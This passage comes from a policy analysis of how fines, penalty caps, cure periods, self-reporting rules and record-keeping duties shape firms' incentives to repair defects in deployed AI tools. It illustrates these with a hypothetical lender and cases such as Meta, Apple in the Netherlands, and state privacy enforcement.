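Revenue-based fines can also grow with time, as they do in cartel law. Bageri and colleagues explain that American sentencing guidelines set the starting fine at about 20% of the sales affected by the cartel over its entire duration. With affected sales of $100 million a year, the starting fine is $20 million after one year and $100 million after five. The EU also considers affected sales and duration when it fines cartels, but caps the fine at 10% of worldwide revenue.

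Two economists at Tilburg University compared such growing fines with fixed ones. In the model of Motchenkova and Kort (2006), in *Analysis of Current Penalty Schemes for Violations of Antitrust Laws*, a firm decides how far to raise its price, from not at all to the full monopoly level. Its illegal gains accumulate over time, and experience makes price-fixing more profitable. Let π be the monopoly profit per period, γ the benefit of experience, T the number of periods and p the chance of an inspection. A fixed fine S prevents price-fixing from the start only if

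S ≥ 2π(1 + γT)/p.

Their example, with ten periods and a 50% chance of inspection, requires a fine of 24 times the monopoly profit per period, which they consider enough to bankrupt the firm. If the fine equals one period's profit, the firm's price-fixing is still at 75% of the maximum in the last period.

They then let the fine equal α times everything the firm has gained so far. The expected fine grows as the violation continues, so the firm gradually reduces its price-fixing and eventually stops. If r is the firm's discount rate, it stops when its accumulated gains reach

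2π(1 + γ/r)/(α·p).

The economists conclude that this design can eventually deter the violation completely, even with moderate fines. But this may happen too late for the victims. In their numerical example, where the fine is twice the accumulated gains and the chance of inspection is 20%, the firm stops only after gaining 17.5 times the per-period monopoly profit.

Motchenkova and Kort also find that once fines are high, raising the chance of punishment has more effect than raising the fine further. That result is for equal absolute increases, but in the formula above, raising either p or α by 10% reduces the gains at the stopping point by the same amount.

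Their main result assumes that the authority can catch the firm only while it is fixing prices, which often fails to hold for AI. The fine covers the firm's whole history, so stopping removes the risk of being fined for past conduct. Suppose the lender could likewise be caught only before it made a repair, with a 2% monthly chance of inspection and a fine of twice its accumulated gains. It gains €2,000 for each month it postpones the repair. After 25 months its gains total €50,000, and the expected fine for waiting another month reaches €2,000, the same amount it would save, so it would make the repair.

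The result changes if old violations remain punishable, because another month then adds only that month's gain to the basis for the fine, whatever the lender gained before. With a 2% chance of a sanction, the fine would have to exceed 50 times the gain to make waiting unprofitable.

Gains are also a worse measure of harm for AI defects than for cartels. A cartel profits by overcharging its customers, so its gains and their losses are closely related. The lender saves €2,000 by waiting a month to fix the defect behind its wrongful denials, while the applicants lose €400,000. A fine of ten times the lender's gain would be only 5% of the applicants' loss.

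A legislature could instead copy the American practice of basing fines on affected sales. Suppose the lender earns €5 million a month from loans that its tool screens, and the fine is 20% of that revenue for every month of the violation. With a 2% chance of a sanction, another month adds €20,000 to the expected penalty, ten times what the lender saves by delaying either of the two larger repairs. This discourages delay, but it doesn't give the lender a reason to fix the more harmful defect first. The fine is the same for the missing notices and the wrongful denials because it depends on the tool's revenue rather than the harm to applicants.

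### Whether GDPR fines change conduct

Meta's case suggests that even a large fine may not be enough to secure compliance. Shortly before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the company changed its terms of service and argued that its contract with users allowed it to use their data for personalized advertising. Ireland's regulator at first accepted this argument, according to Zhou. Other national regulators objected, and the EDPB overruled it. The fines came more than four and a half years after the law took effect.

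Meta did not offer users a choice between consent and a paid version until after Norway's ban and daily charges. As with Google's cookie changes, the effect of the fines is therefore hard to separate from that of other measures.

These cases have no comparison group. A convincing test would follow similar firms before and after a regulator fined some of them and measure a practice that outsiders can observe, such as whether a website lets visitors refuse tracking. It would also have to separate the effect of the fine from that of any order that came with it. The number or total amount of fines cannot show whether fines change firms' practices, because a high total may mean strict enforcement or widespread violations.

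Zhou argues that the GDPR's reliance on national regulators has led to inconsistent enforcement and limited deterrence, and expects similar problems under the AI Act. The argument is based on how the institutions work and does not measure firms' responses, but it is consistent with how expected penalties are calculated. The EDPB says that deterrence depends on the likelihood of a fine as well as its size. If the chance that a national authority sanctions the lender is 0.1% instead of 2%, another month of delay must add €2 million to the final fine, instead of €100,000, before the lender has a financial reason to make the repair.

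## Caps on the total

Some penalty caps rise with a firm's revenue, but many statutes set the cap at a fixed sum. A cap's effect on a deployer depends on how quickly penalties for a defect reach it and whether the count ever restarts.

### What the cap applies to

Brazil's General Data Protection Law allows fines of up to 2% of a firm's revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais (roughly $10 million) per infraction. Daily fines are subject to the same limit. If the regulator treats a month of missing notices as one infraction, failing to notify the last few thousand applicants may add nothing to the fine. The cap hardly matters if each applicant counts as a separate infraction, because no single missing notice would justify a fine near 50 million reais.

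India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act comes closest to a cap per episode, where an episode is everything that follows from one failure. Its schedule sets a maximum fine for each kind of failure, including ₹2.5 billion (a little under $30 million) for inadequate security and ₹2 billion for not reporting a data breach. The schedule does not multiply the maximum by the number of people affected, so it is the same for a breach that exposes 1,000 people as for one that exposes 100 million.

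The US health privacy rule, which covers hospitals, insurers and firms that handle patient data for them, caps the penalties for violating the same requirement in one calendar year at $1.5 million, an amount that inflation adjustments have since raised above $2 million. Each requirement has its own cap, so a hospital that has reached the cap on one still has a reason not to break another, although affecting more patients no longer adds to its penalty for the first. Since 2019 the US health department has applied lower annual caps to less blameworthy violations. Before inflation adjustments, the caps range from $25,000 for organizations that could not reasonably have known about the violation to $1.5 million for wilful neglect left uncorrected.

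Texas's data broker law caps penalties per firm. A broker that fails to register with the state owes at least $100 a day plus its unpaid fees, up to $10,000 in a 12-month period. The daily charge alone reaches that limit within 100 days. A broker that would rather stay hidden can therefore treat the penalty as an annual fee for not registering.

### The lender with a $500,000 cap

Suppose the lender's penalties stop at $500,000 for each defect. The table shows how long each defect takes to reach the cap.

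| Penalty | A: missing notice | B: wrongful denial | C: missing document |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 per violation | 1.5 days (500 applicants) | 25 months (500 denials) | Never |
| $20,000 per violation | 2 hours (25 applicants) | 5 weeks (25 denials) | Never |
| $1,000 a day per defect | 500 days | 500 days | 500 days |
| $100,000 a day per defect | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |

The missing notices (A) were the most urgent repair when the penalty of $1,000 per violation had no cap, but with the cap they are the first to lose their urgency. The penalty reaches the $500,000 cap long before the lender's team could finish the two-month repair, so starting at once saves nothing. The wrongful denials (B) keep adding $400 a month to the expected penalty for 25 months, but that is less than the $2,000 the lender saves by waiting a month, so it repairs neither defect.

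The cap also weakens the incentive to prevent the defect. With a 2% chance of a sanction, the missing notices can add at most $10,000 to the expected penalty, a twentieth of the $200,000 repair cost. A lender that found the defect before launching its tool would pay for the repair only if the chance of a sanction were at least 40%.

Raising the penalty per violation does not help while the cap stays the same. At $20,000 per violation, the missing notices reach the cap in about two hours. A month of wrongful denials would at first add $8,000 to the expected penalty, but the 25th denial reaches the cap in the sixth week, before the team could complete the repair.

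If the penalty for each defect is capped at $500,000, a charge of $1,000 a day gives the lender a reason to replace the missing document (C) only for the first 500 days. If it discovers the gap on day 501, it leaves the document missing because the penalty has stopped growing. If the cap covers the whole firm instead, the missing notices, at $1,000 per violation, reach it by the second day, and the other two defects add nothing to the total.

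An annual cap restores the incentive to make the repair each January, but only until the lender reaches the cap again. With a cap of $500,000 per calendar year, the missing notices reach it on January 2, and each new year adds $10,000 to the expected penalty. Waiting a year saves the lender about $24,000, so it still waits. If the annual cap were $1.5 million, each new year would add $30,000, and the lender would make the repair. But once it had passed the cap, further delay would add nothing to the penalty until the next January 1, so it would wait until November to start the two-month repair. As a result, 100,000 more applicants would go without a notice than if it had started in January.

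A legislature could avoid this by dividing the same $1.5 million into monthly caps of $125,000. Each month of missing notices would then add $2,500 to the expected penalty, slightly more than the lender saves by waiting, so it would have a reason to start immediately.

### Apple and the Dutch dating apps

In 2022 Apple paid a weekly penalty in the Netherlands until the total reached the cap. The dispute was about payments in dating apps, not AI, but it shows how a large firm behaved before and after that point.

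On August 24, 2021, the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) found that Apple was abusing its control of the iPhone's App Store. Dating apps had to use Apple's payment system, could not direct customers to other ways of paying and usually owed Apple a 30% commission. If Apple did not change all three terms within two months, it would owe €10 million a week, up to €100 million. Apple went to court, and ACM agreed to wait for the ruling. In December a judge suspended the part of the order about the commission, halved the penalty to €5 million a week, up to €50 million, and ruled that nothing would accrue before January 15, 2022.

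The table follows the dates in ACM's *Invordering last onder dwangsom Apple* (2022), the decision to collect the money, and in its public notices.

| Date in 2022 | Event | Penalties so far |
|---|---|---|
| January 14 | Apple sends ACM a compliance plan | None |
| February 4 | Apple publishes new terms | €10 million |
| March 26 | The tenth weekly penalty falls due | €50 million |
| March 27 | Apple makes a new proposal | €50 million |
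| March 30 | Apple publishes revised terms | €50 million |
| June 11 | ACM announces that Apple complies | €50 million |

ACM did not count the January plan as compliance, because the plan changed no terms. ACM rejected the February terms for four reasons. A dating company that wanted its own payment system had to release a separate app for the Dutch store, and would have had to persuade its customers to switch. The company had to choose between taking payments inside the app and linking to its website. Its payment provider had to meet Apple's requirements, such as supporting Apple Pay. And the app had to show customers a notice before each purchase, which ACM thought would discourage them from buying.

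In March Apple dropped the separate app. ACM saw some improvement but still found the terms unreasonable, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's dutch dating app proposals still fail to please regulator*. iThinkDifferent reported that the final changes let companies use both payment options and adjusted the notices and the requirements for payment providers.

Apple maintained that it had complied on February 4. ACM set out and rejected its arguments in *Besluit van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt op de bezwaren van Apple* (2023). Apple said that ACM was reading the order too broadly, because it covered only the Dutch store, and that a separate app would keep other payment systems out of the rest of the world. Without one, Apple argued, it would have had to check for misuse at great expense, on top of reviewing 100,000 apps a week. It said a second app would cost developers little because they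 could reuse their existing code. Apple also described the notices as factual, and called it excessively formal to charge €5 million for sending proof of compliance late.

The District Court of Rotterdam upheld almost all of ACM's decision on June 16, 2025, and refused to refund the €50 million. *A swipe at Apple's power*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that Apple won one point: it had to allow dating companies either their own payment system or an external link, but not both. ACM announced that the ruling also revived the order about the commission, with a new penalty of €5 million a week up to €50 million. Apple appealed, and in March 2026 ACM postponed enforcement of the commission order until six weeks after the appeal ruling, because Apple was discussing its fees with the European Commission.

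In February 2022 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that Apple "essentially prefers paying periodic fines", according to TechCentral's *Apple accused of preferring fines over obeying antitrust order* (2022). Some of the record supports her view that Apple was delaying on purpose. ACM announced Apple's compliance 291 days after the order, but penalties accrued for only 70 of those days. Another 77 days passed after Apple reached the cap, and they would have cost it €55 million more at the weekly rate, which was about 0.3% of its average weekly profit that year. ACM also inferred from Apple's offer to drop the separate app that the app had not been technically necessary.

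Apple made its new proposal one day after the final penalty, but the cap alone does not explain the timing. If Apple had cared only about the penalties under this order, it would have made the proposal before the tenth payment or had no reason to make it afterward. One likely explanation is that Apple wanted to avoid a second order. On March 28, ACM said it might impose one, possibly with higher penalties, if the new terms fell short. The two sides had also been negotiating for weeks, so the proposal may not have been ready earlier.

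Apple's gain from waiting is unclear too. The judge had suspended the part of the order about the commission, so that income was not directly at stake during the ten weeks. Apple may have been more worried about setting a precedent for other apps and countries. The court later agreed with Apple on one point, so at least some of its resistance was a real disagreement about what it had to do. The record is therefore consistent with strategic delay but doesn't prove it. The case does show that a cap in an order is less final than a cap on everything a firm can owe, because the authority can issue another order.

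### Harford on limited fines

A regulator that cannot raise the maximum fine can still choose which violations incur it. *Violation-minimizing fine schedules* (Harford, 1987) studies a polluting firm whose fine is capped in each period. For a given amount of monitoring, excess pollution is lowest when the regulator fines the firm nothing up to a critical level and the maximum above it.

A short calculation shows why. Let F be the maximum fine, p the chance that the firm has to pay, f(x) the fine for violations at level x, and c(x) the cost of reducing violations to that level. A firm that ignores the rule completely expects to pay p·F. It will reduce its violations to x only if

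c(x) ≤ p·[F − f(x)].

The right-hand side is largest when f(x) is zero. Any fine at the lower level narrows the gap between partial compliance and none, which makes partial compliance less attractive.

Suppose the lender's employees can send notices by hand for $1.90 each, and the penalty has a monthly cap of $500,000. With a 2% chance of a sanction, the lender can avoid at most $10,000 in expected penalties each month.

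| Monthly penalty | Notices sent out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| $1,000 for each missing notice, up to the cap | None |
| $50 for each missing notice, up to the cap | None |
| Nothing for 5,000 or fewer missing notices, $500,000 for more | 5,000 |

At a penalty of $1,000 per notice, the lender would have to spend $18,050 on 9,500 notices before its penalty fell at all. At $50 per notice, each notice sent avoids only $1 in expected penalties. The all-or-nothing schedule leads the lender to spend $9,500 on 5,000 notices to avoid $10,000.

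Harford assumed that the regulator knows each firm's costs. If sending a notice actually cost $2.10, 5,000 of them would cost $10,500, and the lender would send none. A regulator that sets one threshold for many deployers will often misjudge their costs in this way. The schedule also excuses half of the missing notices, and it gives a firm no reason to do better than the threshold or to limit the damage after crossing it. The schedule suits duties that a deployer can meet to a measurable degree, such as keeping an error rate low, when the regulator has good information about costs.

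### A model of India's law

With a fixed maximum, a government can still strengthen deterrence by catching more violations. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that this is where India's effort should go before the main duties in its data protection law begin in May 2027. In their model, a company pays k a year to comply. If it does not comply, it faces a fine F and a loss of reputation L with probability ρ, which combines the chance of a breach with the chance that the authorities detect and punish it. The company complies if

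k < ρ·(F + L).

Darapaneni and colleagues give an example in which compliance costs ₹10 crore, the fine is the maximum of ₹250 crore, and the loss of reputation costs ₹100 crore. With a 15% chance of a sanction, breaking the law costs ₹52.5 crore on average, about five times as much as complying. The company would comply if the chance of a sanction were above 2.9%. They conclude that the fines are already large enough, and that the weak point would be an enforcement board with too few resources.

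They also show how audits raise the chance of detection. An auditor who checks eight of a company's 20 security controls and notices 80% of the faults in them has a 32% chance of catching any given faulty control. The chance rises to about 69% over three annual audits. Automated checks and a focus on the riskiest controls could raise it further without more auditors.

The conclusion depends on illustrative figures. If the company expected a fine of only ₹12.5 crore and a reputational loss of ₹10 crore, it would comply only if the chance of a sanction were above 44%. The cap itself could leave the largest companies undeterred, because a company that would have to spend more than ₹350 crore a year on compliance would break the law even if it were certain to be caught. Better detection therefore helps most where compliance is cheap compared with the maximum fine. Darapaneni and colleagues leave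 open whether fixed caps or penalties based on revenue would deter Indian firms better.

The model also treats compliance as a single choice. It explains why a company might invest in security before a breach, but not how soon it would repair a defect once it faced the maximum penalty.

### Four arguments for caps

**Bankruptcy.** An uncapped penalty can bankrupt a firm, which hurts its employees and customers and may leave less money for victims. But a fixed cap protects firms unevenly. A limit of $500,000 could still bankrupt a lender with assets of $300,000, while one with $50 million hardly needs the protection. At $1,000 per missing notice, the larger lender would reach the cap after a day and a half, and further violations would add no penalty. Without the cap, the penalties would take five months to exhaust its assets. Payment by instalments or a limit based on assets would protect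 firms while weakening the incentive less.

A cap also has the advantage of limiting what a deployer can gain by moving risky work into a subsidiary with few assets. Heyes describes research by Ringleb and Wiggins, who found that American companies did this with environmentally risky work so that a large claim could not reach the parent. A deployer could do the same with an AI tool to protect most of its wealth from an uncapped penalty, but a $500,000 cap would limit the saving to $500,000.

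A cap gives insurers a known maximum loss, which makes the risk easier to price, and an insured firm is more likely to be able to compensate its victims. But insurers already limit what they pay under each policy, whatever the statute allows. The argument is also weaker for caps on penalties than for caps on compensation, because many legal systems restrict insurance against fines. Insurance can also weaken the incentive to make repairs. If the lender's insurer paid the whole penalty and charged the same premium regardless of delay, another month of missing notices would cost the lender nothing. An insurer could avoid this by requiring prompt repairs.

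**Proportionality.** A cap prevents a trivial failure from producing an enormous penalty, without leaving the decision to a judge. But the right limit for one defect is wrong for another. The harm from missing notices takes five months to reach $500,000, while the harm from wrongful denials reaches that amount in five weeks and keeps growing.

If the total penalty is too high, lowering the rate is usually better than capping the total. At $50 per missing notice with no cap, the lender would owe $500,000 for the first month, the same as at $1,000 with the cap. But each later month would still add $10,000 to its expected penalty, five times what it saves by waiting. A legislature that wants a high rate for the first victims could lower the rate for later ones instead of capping the total. If the penalty were $1,000 for each of the first 500 missing notices and $15 for each one after that, each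 later month would still add $3,000 to the expected penalty, enough to prompt the repair.

Darapaneni and colleagues warn that severe penalties combined with uncertainty can make firms give up uses of data that the regulator would have allowed. They list guidance, safe harbours, supervised trials and proportionate penalties as remedies.

A cap could keep a service available but also allow its harm to continue. The image-editing service in the Minnesota example earns one cent per edit and has a 1% chance of paying $500,000 for each unlawful image. With a $5 million cap, its expected penalty would never exceed $50,000, so it could profitably stay open if it expected more than 5 million edits. After ten unlawful images, however, further ones would not add to the penalty, so the service would have no financial reason to keep filtering requests.

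Lowering the rate to $100 per image would preserve that reason. The expected penalty for an unlawful image would be $1, and the service would refuse only requests with more than a one-in-100 chance of being unlawful. That may be far too lenient for images that can ruin someone's life, and a legislature might reasonably accept losing some lawful edits to prevent such images.

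## Cure periods, self-reporting and repeat violations

A cap stops a penalty from growing, but a cure period can erase what has already accrued. Other rules make a second violation carry a higher penalty than the first. These rules strongly affect a deployer's incentives to look for its own defects and keep records of them.

### Sixty days in Texas and Colorado

The AI provisions of the Texas Business and Commerce Code and Colorado's AI statute both give a deployer 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies it. The two laws differ on most other points.

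| | Texas | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| When the attorney general must give notice | Before any lawsuit | Before any enforcement action, if a cure seems possible |
| Knowing or repeated violations | Same right to cure | No right to cure |
| What the firm must send | A written statement, with documents showing how it cured the violation | Nothing specified |
| Expiry | None | January 1, 2030 |

Texas gives a firm 60 days to cure a violation, whether it broke the law knowingly or by honest mistake, and even if this is its fifth notice. To cure the violation, the firm must confirm in writing that it has changed its internal policies to prevent another one. Breaching that statement carries a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000, the same range as for failing to cure the violation.

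Colorado's exception for repeated violations could be very wide. The enforcement section doesn't define "repeatedly", and the state's consumer act counts a separate violation for each consumer. By that count, a lender whose software failed to send 10,000 notices has broken the law 10,000 times and has no right to a cure period. If only a violation after an earlier notice of violation counts as a repeat, the same lender gets its 60 days to cure.

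It is also unclear whether Colorado's attorney general can seek an injunction during the cure period. The law firm summary *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, 2026) says the period delays only civil penalties, but the signed text gives this reading little support. It requires notice before "any enforcement action", and it lets the attorney general skip the cure period "before seeking penalties or other relief" only for knowing or repeated violations. That exception would not need to mention other relief if the attorney general could always seek it immediately. In Texas, the 60-day bar covers every lawsuit under the act, including one for an injunction, so a deployer could keep using an unlawful tool for two months after the attorney general identified the problem.

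### Before the notice and after it

If every violation is curable and the lender is sure it can meet the deadline, its expected penalty is zero until a notice arrives, however many violations it commits and however high the penalty rate. As with periodic penalty payments, the lender is better off waiting for the regulator, and at the same 2% monthly chance it saves the same amount.

The incentive after the notice is much stronger than under a periodic payment. A firm that misses the deadline in an order starts paying from that day, but a firm that misses a cure deadline can owe money for everything it did before. Let F be the penalty that has accrued by the time of the notice, q the chance that the firm will have to pay it if it does nothing, and c the cost of the repair. Even if it ignores future violations, the firm cures if

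q·F > c.

Old violations normally don't affect when a firm makes a repair, but here they provide most of the incentive, because the repair cancels the penalties for them. After a year of missing notices at $1,000 per violation, the lender could owe $120 million, and a $200,000 repair would cancel all of it.

If the notice also covers a year of wrongful denials, and each denial counts as one violation, the penalties for them have reached only $240,000. The lender's one repair team needs two months to fix each defect, so it can finish only one within the cure period. Unless the lender hired a second team, it would fix the missing notices first and leave the wrongful denials, which are more harmful, for later.

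A firm that needs more than 60 days for a repair can't rely on the cure period. If the lender needed five months to retrain a model, it would have to account for the penalty from the start. The right to cure therefore excuses delay mainly for defects that a firm could have fixed quickly.

The incentive to wait also depends on what a cure must include, which neither enforcement section defines. If the lender only has to send notices from now on, last year's applicants get nothing. If it must also send the overdue notices, it pays later for what it should have sent earlier, so waiting still costs no more than complying would have. Compensation would make a bigger difference. If curing the wrongful denials meant repaying applicants' losses in full, the lender would make the repair before any notice of violation arrived, just as it would if it owed compensation on top of a penalty.

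Colorado's attorney general decides whether a cure is possible, and could reasonably conclude that failure to send a notice due within 30 days can no longer be cured after 90. According to an official summary from the Colorado General Assembly, the duty to offer a cure applies only to actions begun before January 1, 2030. The attorney general could apparently wait until then to sue over violations from 2029 without offering a cure, so deployers will have less reason to count on one as that date approaches.

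### How many firms cured

State privacy laws have had cure periods for longer than AI laws have. California's gave firms 30 days to fix a violation after being notified. In July 2021, a year after enforcement began, the state's attorney general reported that 75% of notified firms had complied in time, according to Holland & Knight's *California Attorney General Previews Enforcement Strategy* (2021). The other 25% were either still within the 30 days or under investigation.

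In every example that the attorney general published, the firm cured the violation and paid no penalty (Kelley Drye, *CCPA Update*). The first public enforcement action came in August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora settled for $1.2 million (Andres, 2025, *Lessons Learned 3 Years After First CCPA Enforcement Action*). The right to cure ended in January 2023.

Until the end of 2024, Connecticut gave firms 60 days to cure violations. Six months after its privacy law took effect, the state had sent more than a dozen cure notices, ten of them about privacy policies. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Report to the General Assembly's General Law Committee* (2024) describes several quick corrections, some of which went beyond what the office had asked for. But some fixes were partial, every case needed follow-up, and the office could not say how many firms had fully cured their violations.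 By the end of 2024, it had sent more than two dozen notices about privacy policies, and nearly all the firms had taken steps to comply, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Updated Enforcement Report Pursuant to Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2025).

The ticket seller TicketNetwork was an exception. It received a notice in November 2023 about a privacy policy that was hard to read, left out some consumer rights and offered broken tools for using the others. It didn't fix these problems until December 2024, about 11 months after the deadline, and paid $85,000 in the state's first settlement under the law, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025* (2026). A privacy policy is cheap to rewrite, so neglect seems a likelier explanation than strategic delay. A notice can't speed up repairs at a firm that doesn't read it, and the Attorney General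 complains in the same report that some firms don't monitor their privacy email addresses.

Oregon gave firms 30 days to cure violations of its Consumer Privacy Act. In the law's first year, the state opened and closed 38 cure matters, out of 91 relevant complaints, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *OCPA One Year Enforcement Report 2025* (2025). Most of the companies updated their privacy notices or improved the tools consumers use to exercise their privacy rights, according to the department's press release, *Attorney General Rayfield Releases One Year Report on Oregon Consumer Privacy Act*. A closed matter does not necessarily mean the violation was fully cured, and open matters stay confidential.

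These figures support the prediction that firms act once they receive a notice. They can't show how many firms left a violation in place because they had received no notice, or how long the violations had lasted. There is a hint in Connecticut, where the office was still finding privacy policies with obvious gaps that firms had not updated for years, well after the state's law took effect.

The counts also over-represent violations that are easy to see and fix. Between October 2024 and the end of 2025, Connecticut issued only two violation notices under its rules on minors' privacy. It relied more on requests for information, because many of the problems it found were complex and hard to fix. The lender's missing notices resemble a faulty privacy policy, which an official can check from a desk. Its wrongful denials are more like the problems with minors' data, so a high cure rate for privacy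 policies is weak evidence of how quickly a deployer would correct a faulty model.

Starting in January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many cure periods the office offered deployers and how many of those periods deployers failed to meet. These reports will be more useful than a single percentage, but the statute doesn't require them to include how long each violation lasted or how many people it affected.

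Letting people outside the regulator start the cure period would shorten the wait. The law firm ZwillGen describes a case in which California counted the 30 days from an advocacy group's published report on a company's faulty opt-out link. The state also built an online tool that let consumers draft their own notices. If rejected applicants could start a lender's cure period with their own notices, the lender would expect a notice sooner and save less by waiting for one.

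### Warnings and limited resources

A regulator with a small staff may have good reason to warn firms first. Nyborg and Telle (2004), in *The Role of Warnings in Regulation*, modelled a regulator that can prosecute only a limited number of firms. Most firms comply when violations are rare, because each violator is likely to be prosecuted. As violations become more common, that likelihood falls, and even firms that would normally comply may stop.

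Suppose an office can bring five cases a year, the penalty is $1 million and compliance costs $200,000. If 20 firms break the law by mistake, each has a 25% chance of prosecution and an expected penalty of $250,000, which is more than the cost of complying, so other firms have no financial reason to violate on purpose. If 30 firms make the mistake, the expected penalty falls to about $167,000, and other firms can expect to save money by violating on purpose. A warning lets the 30 firms correct their mistakes, which leaves the office free to prosecute anyone who ignores it.

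The Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the new AI law in its first budget year, assuming the department would need less than half of one extra employee. With that little added staff, the department could not sue every deployer with a missing notice, but it could send a lot of letters.

Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, showed how a regulator can get more from a small fine by watching past violators more closely. The regulator puts firms into an ordinary group, which it rarely inspects, and a target group, which it inspects often. A firm that fails an inspection moves to the target group, and it can return to the ordinary group if a later inspection finds that it complies. Let c now be the monthly cost of compliance, p the chance of an inspection in the target group, F the fine there and D the present value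 of returning to the ordinary group. If one clean inspection is enough to return, a firm in the target group complies when

c ≤ p·F + p·D.

Suppose compliance costs $10,000 a month, the chance of inspection is 20% in the target group and 2% in the ordinary group, and a first violation brings no fine. With a 1% monthly cost of capital, returning to the ordinary group is worth about $43,000 to the firm, so a fine of about $6,500 is enough to make it comply while in the target group. Without the prospect of returning, the fine would have to be $50,000.

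But the firm complies only while it is in the target group. In the ordinary group it breaks the law for an average of 50 months before an inspection catches it, then complies for about five months and starts breaking the law again. The scheme also fits recurring costs, such as human review of refusals, better than a one-time software repair, which a firm wouldn't undo after a clean inspection.

Colorado's design resembles Harrington's if a repeat violation means one that follows an earlier notice. A deployer that cures in time after its first notice pays no penalty, but a later violation can bring one without warning. Texas doesn't treat later violations differently, so a deployer there can go back to waiting for a notice after every cure.

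### Reporting a violation before anyone finds it

A regulator can also reward firms for coming forward. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, proposed setting the penalty for a firm that reports itself slightly below the expected penalty for staying silent. If a lender has a 2% chance of paying $10 million for its missing notices, it would rather report them and pay $190,000 than bear an expected penalty of $200,000. Breaking the law still costs the lender almost as much, so deterrence hardly changes, and the state saves the cost of an investigation.

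Innes (1999), in *Remediation and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, added early repair to the benefits of self-reporting. A firm that reports a violation can fix the problem at once, whereas one that stays silent may fix it only if the regulator catches it. Early repair matters most for defects that do a lot of harm each month, such as the lender's wrongful denials.

However, a discount can't persuade a firm to report its violations if staying silent carries little risk. Suppose the lender has made 240 wrongful denials over a year and would have to make the $200,000 repair if it reported them. If it stays silent, it has a 2% chance of having to make the repair and pay the penalty. Even if reporting removed the whole penalty, the lender would stay silent unless the penalty were above about $41,000 per denial.

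A right to cure makes self-reporting even less attractive. A firm that can wait for a notice, then fix the violation and avoid the penalty, has no reason to report early if doing so means paying even a small sum. A legislature that wanted both a right to cure and self-reporting could waive the penalty only for cured violations the firm reported itself, and charge a reduced penalty for those it cured only after a notice.

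### Whether to keep the logs

A deployer's logs can contain evidence of its violations. The logs may record which version of a model scored each applicant, what it recommended and whether a notice went out. But they also help the deployer find defects and defend itself against false claims.

Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, studied offenders who can spend money to lower their chance of being caught. A higher fine gives them a reason to spend more on avoidance, which wastes resources and weakens enforcement, so the best fine may be below the maximum. Keeping no logs is a cheap form of avoidance. Let p be the chance of a sanction without logs, q the higher chance with them, F the potential penalty and v the value of the logs to the firm. A firm that considers only money keeps them if

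v > (q − p)·F.

Suppose keeping logs raises the lender's chance of a sanction from 2% to 10%. If 10,000 notices are missing and the penalty is $1,000 for each, the logs add $800,000 to the lender's expected penalty. At $20,000 for each, they add $16 million, so a higher penalty makes keeping the logs much riskier.

The table shows how the rules change this calculation at $1,000 per notice. The third row assumes that the attorney general has an even chance of proving, with the logs, that the lender knew about the defect, and no chance without them.

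| Rule | Effect of keeping logs on the expected penalty |
|---|---|
| No right to cure | Adds $800,000 |
| Right to cure every violation | None |
| Right to cure, except for knowing violations | Adds $500,000 |
| No liability for violations found through testing | Removes $200,000 |

The second row contains one of the best arguments for cure periods. A deployer that can always cure in time does not risk penalties by keeping records, and in Texas it may need them to document the cure. Colorado's exception restores some of that risk, though mainly for logs that somebody has read. A lender that keeps its logs but never analyses them gives the attorney general little proof that it knew about the defect, so it is more likely to keep its right to cure. The exception can therefore encourage a firm not to examine its own data, as a higher rate for intentional violations can.

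But the same exception discourages a firm from leaving a known defect in place. At $1,000 per violation and a 2% chance of an investigation, the lender would send its missing notices if it thought the attorney general had more than a 1% chance of proving that it knew of the defect. It would leave the wrongful denials in place even if proof were certain.

Colorado's three-year record-keeping duty limits the choice. The records include version identifiers, change logs and documents on material fixes, according to Byte Back (2026), a law blog. They can show when a defect began and when the firm corrected it. After a complaint, the Texas attorney general can demand the metrics a firm uses to evaluate its AI system, the system's known limitations and a description of how the firm monitors it. A deployer that has measured nothing has less to hand over, though its lack of monitoring may itself look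 bad.

### The Texas testing defence

Under the Texas Business and Commerce Code, a court cannot find a defendant liable for a violation that the defendant discovers through testing, including adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. The defence also covers violations that the defendant discovers through other people's feedback or by following state agencies' guidelines. It covers violations discovered through an internal review too, if the defendant substantially complies with a recognized framework for managing AI risks.

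The defence's wording requires the firm only to discover the violation, not to fix it or tell anyone about it. Read literally, the defence would protect a deployer that tested its tool, found a violation and left it in place for years. The deployer would face no extra penalty for the delay, even after the 60-day cure period had ended.

The part about feedback could be even broader, because it covers feedback from any person "who believes a violation has occurred". A customer's complaint fits those words, and the attorney general's own notice arguably does too. A court would have good reason to reject a reading that lets nearly every defendant escape, but the text doesn't show which feedback to exclude.

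Several of the act's prohibitions also depend on intent. An employer that learns from a test that its hiring tool rejects older applicants, and then keeps using it, may have given the attorney general evidence of intent to discriminate. Because the test result could then be used against the employer as well as to support the defence, a cautious firm would fix the tool.

Colorado's 2024 AI act, which the legislature repealed before it took effect, had a similar defence but required the firm to cure any violation it found. Byte Back explains that the 60-day cure period replaced the old act's defences. That change rewards firms for fixing violations after a notice rather than for finding and fixing them on their own. Texas could require firms to fix a violation within, say, 60 days of discovering it, which would keep the incentive to test and remove the incentive to delay.

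### Higher penalties for repeat violations

New York's RAISE Act regulates the largest AI developers and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its penalty section, New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each subsequent one, depending on severity. It penalizes the same kinds of failure as California's SB 53, such as not reporting a safety incident. The act doesn't apply to deployers, but a legislature could use the same scale for them.

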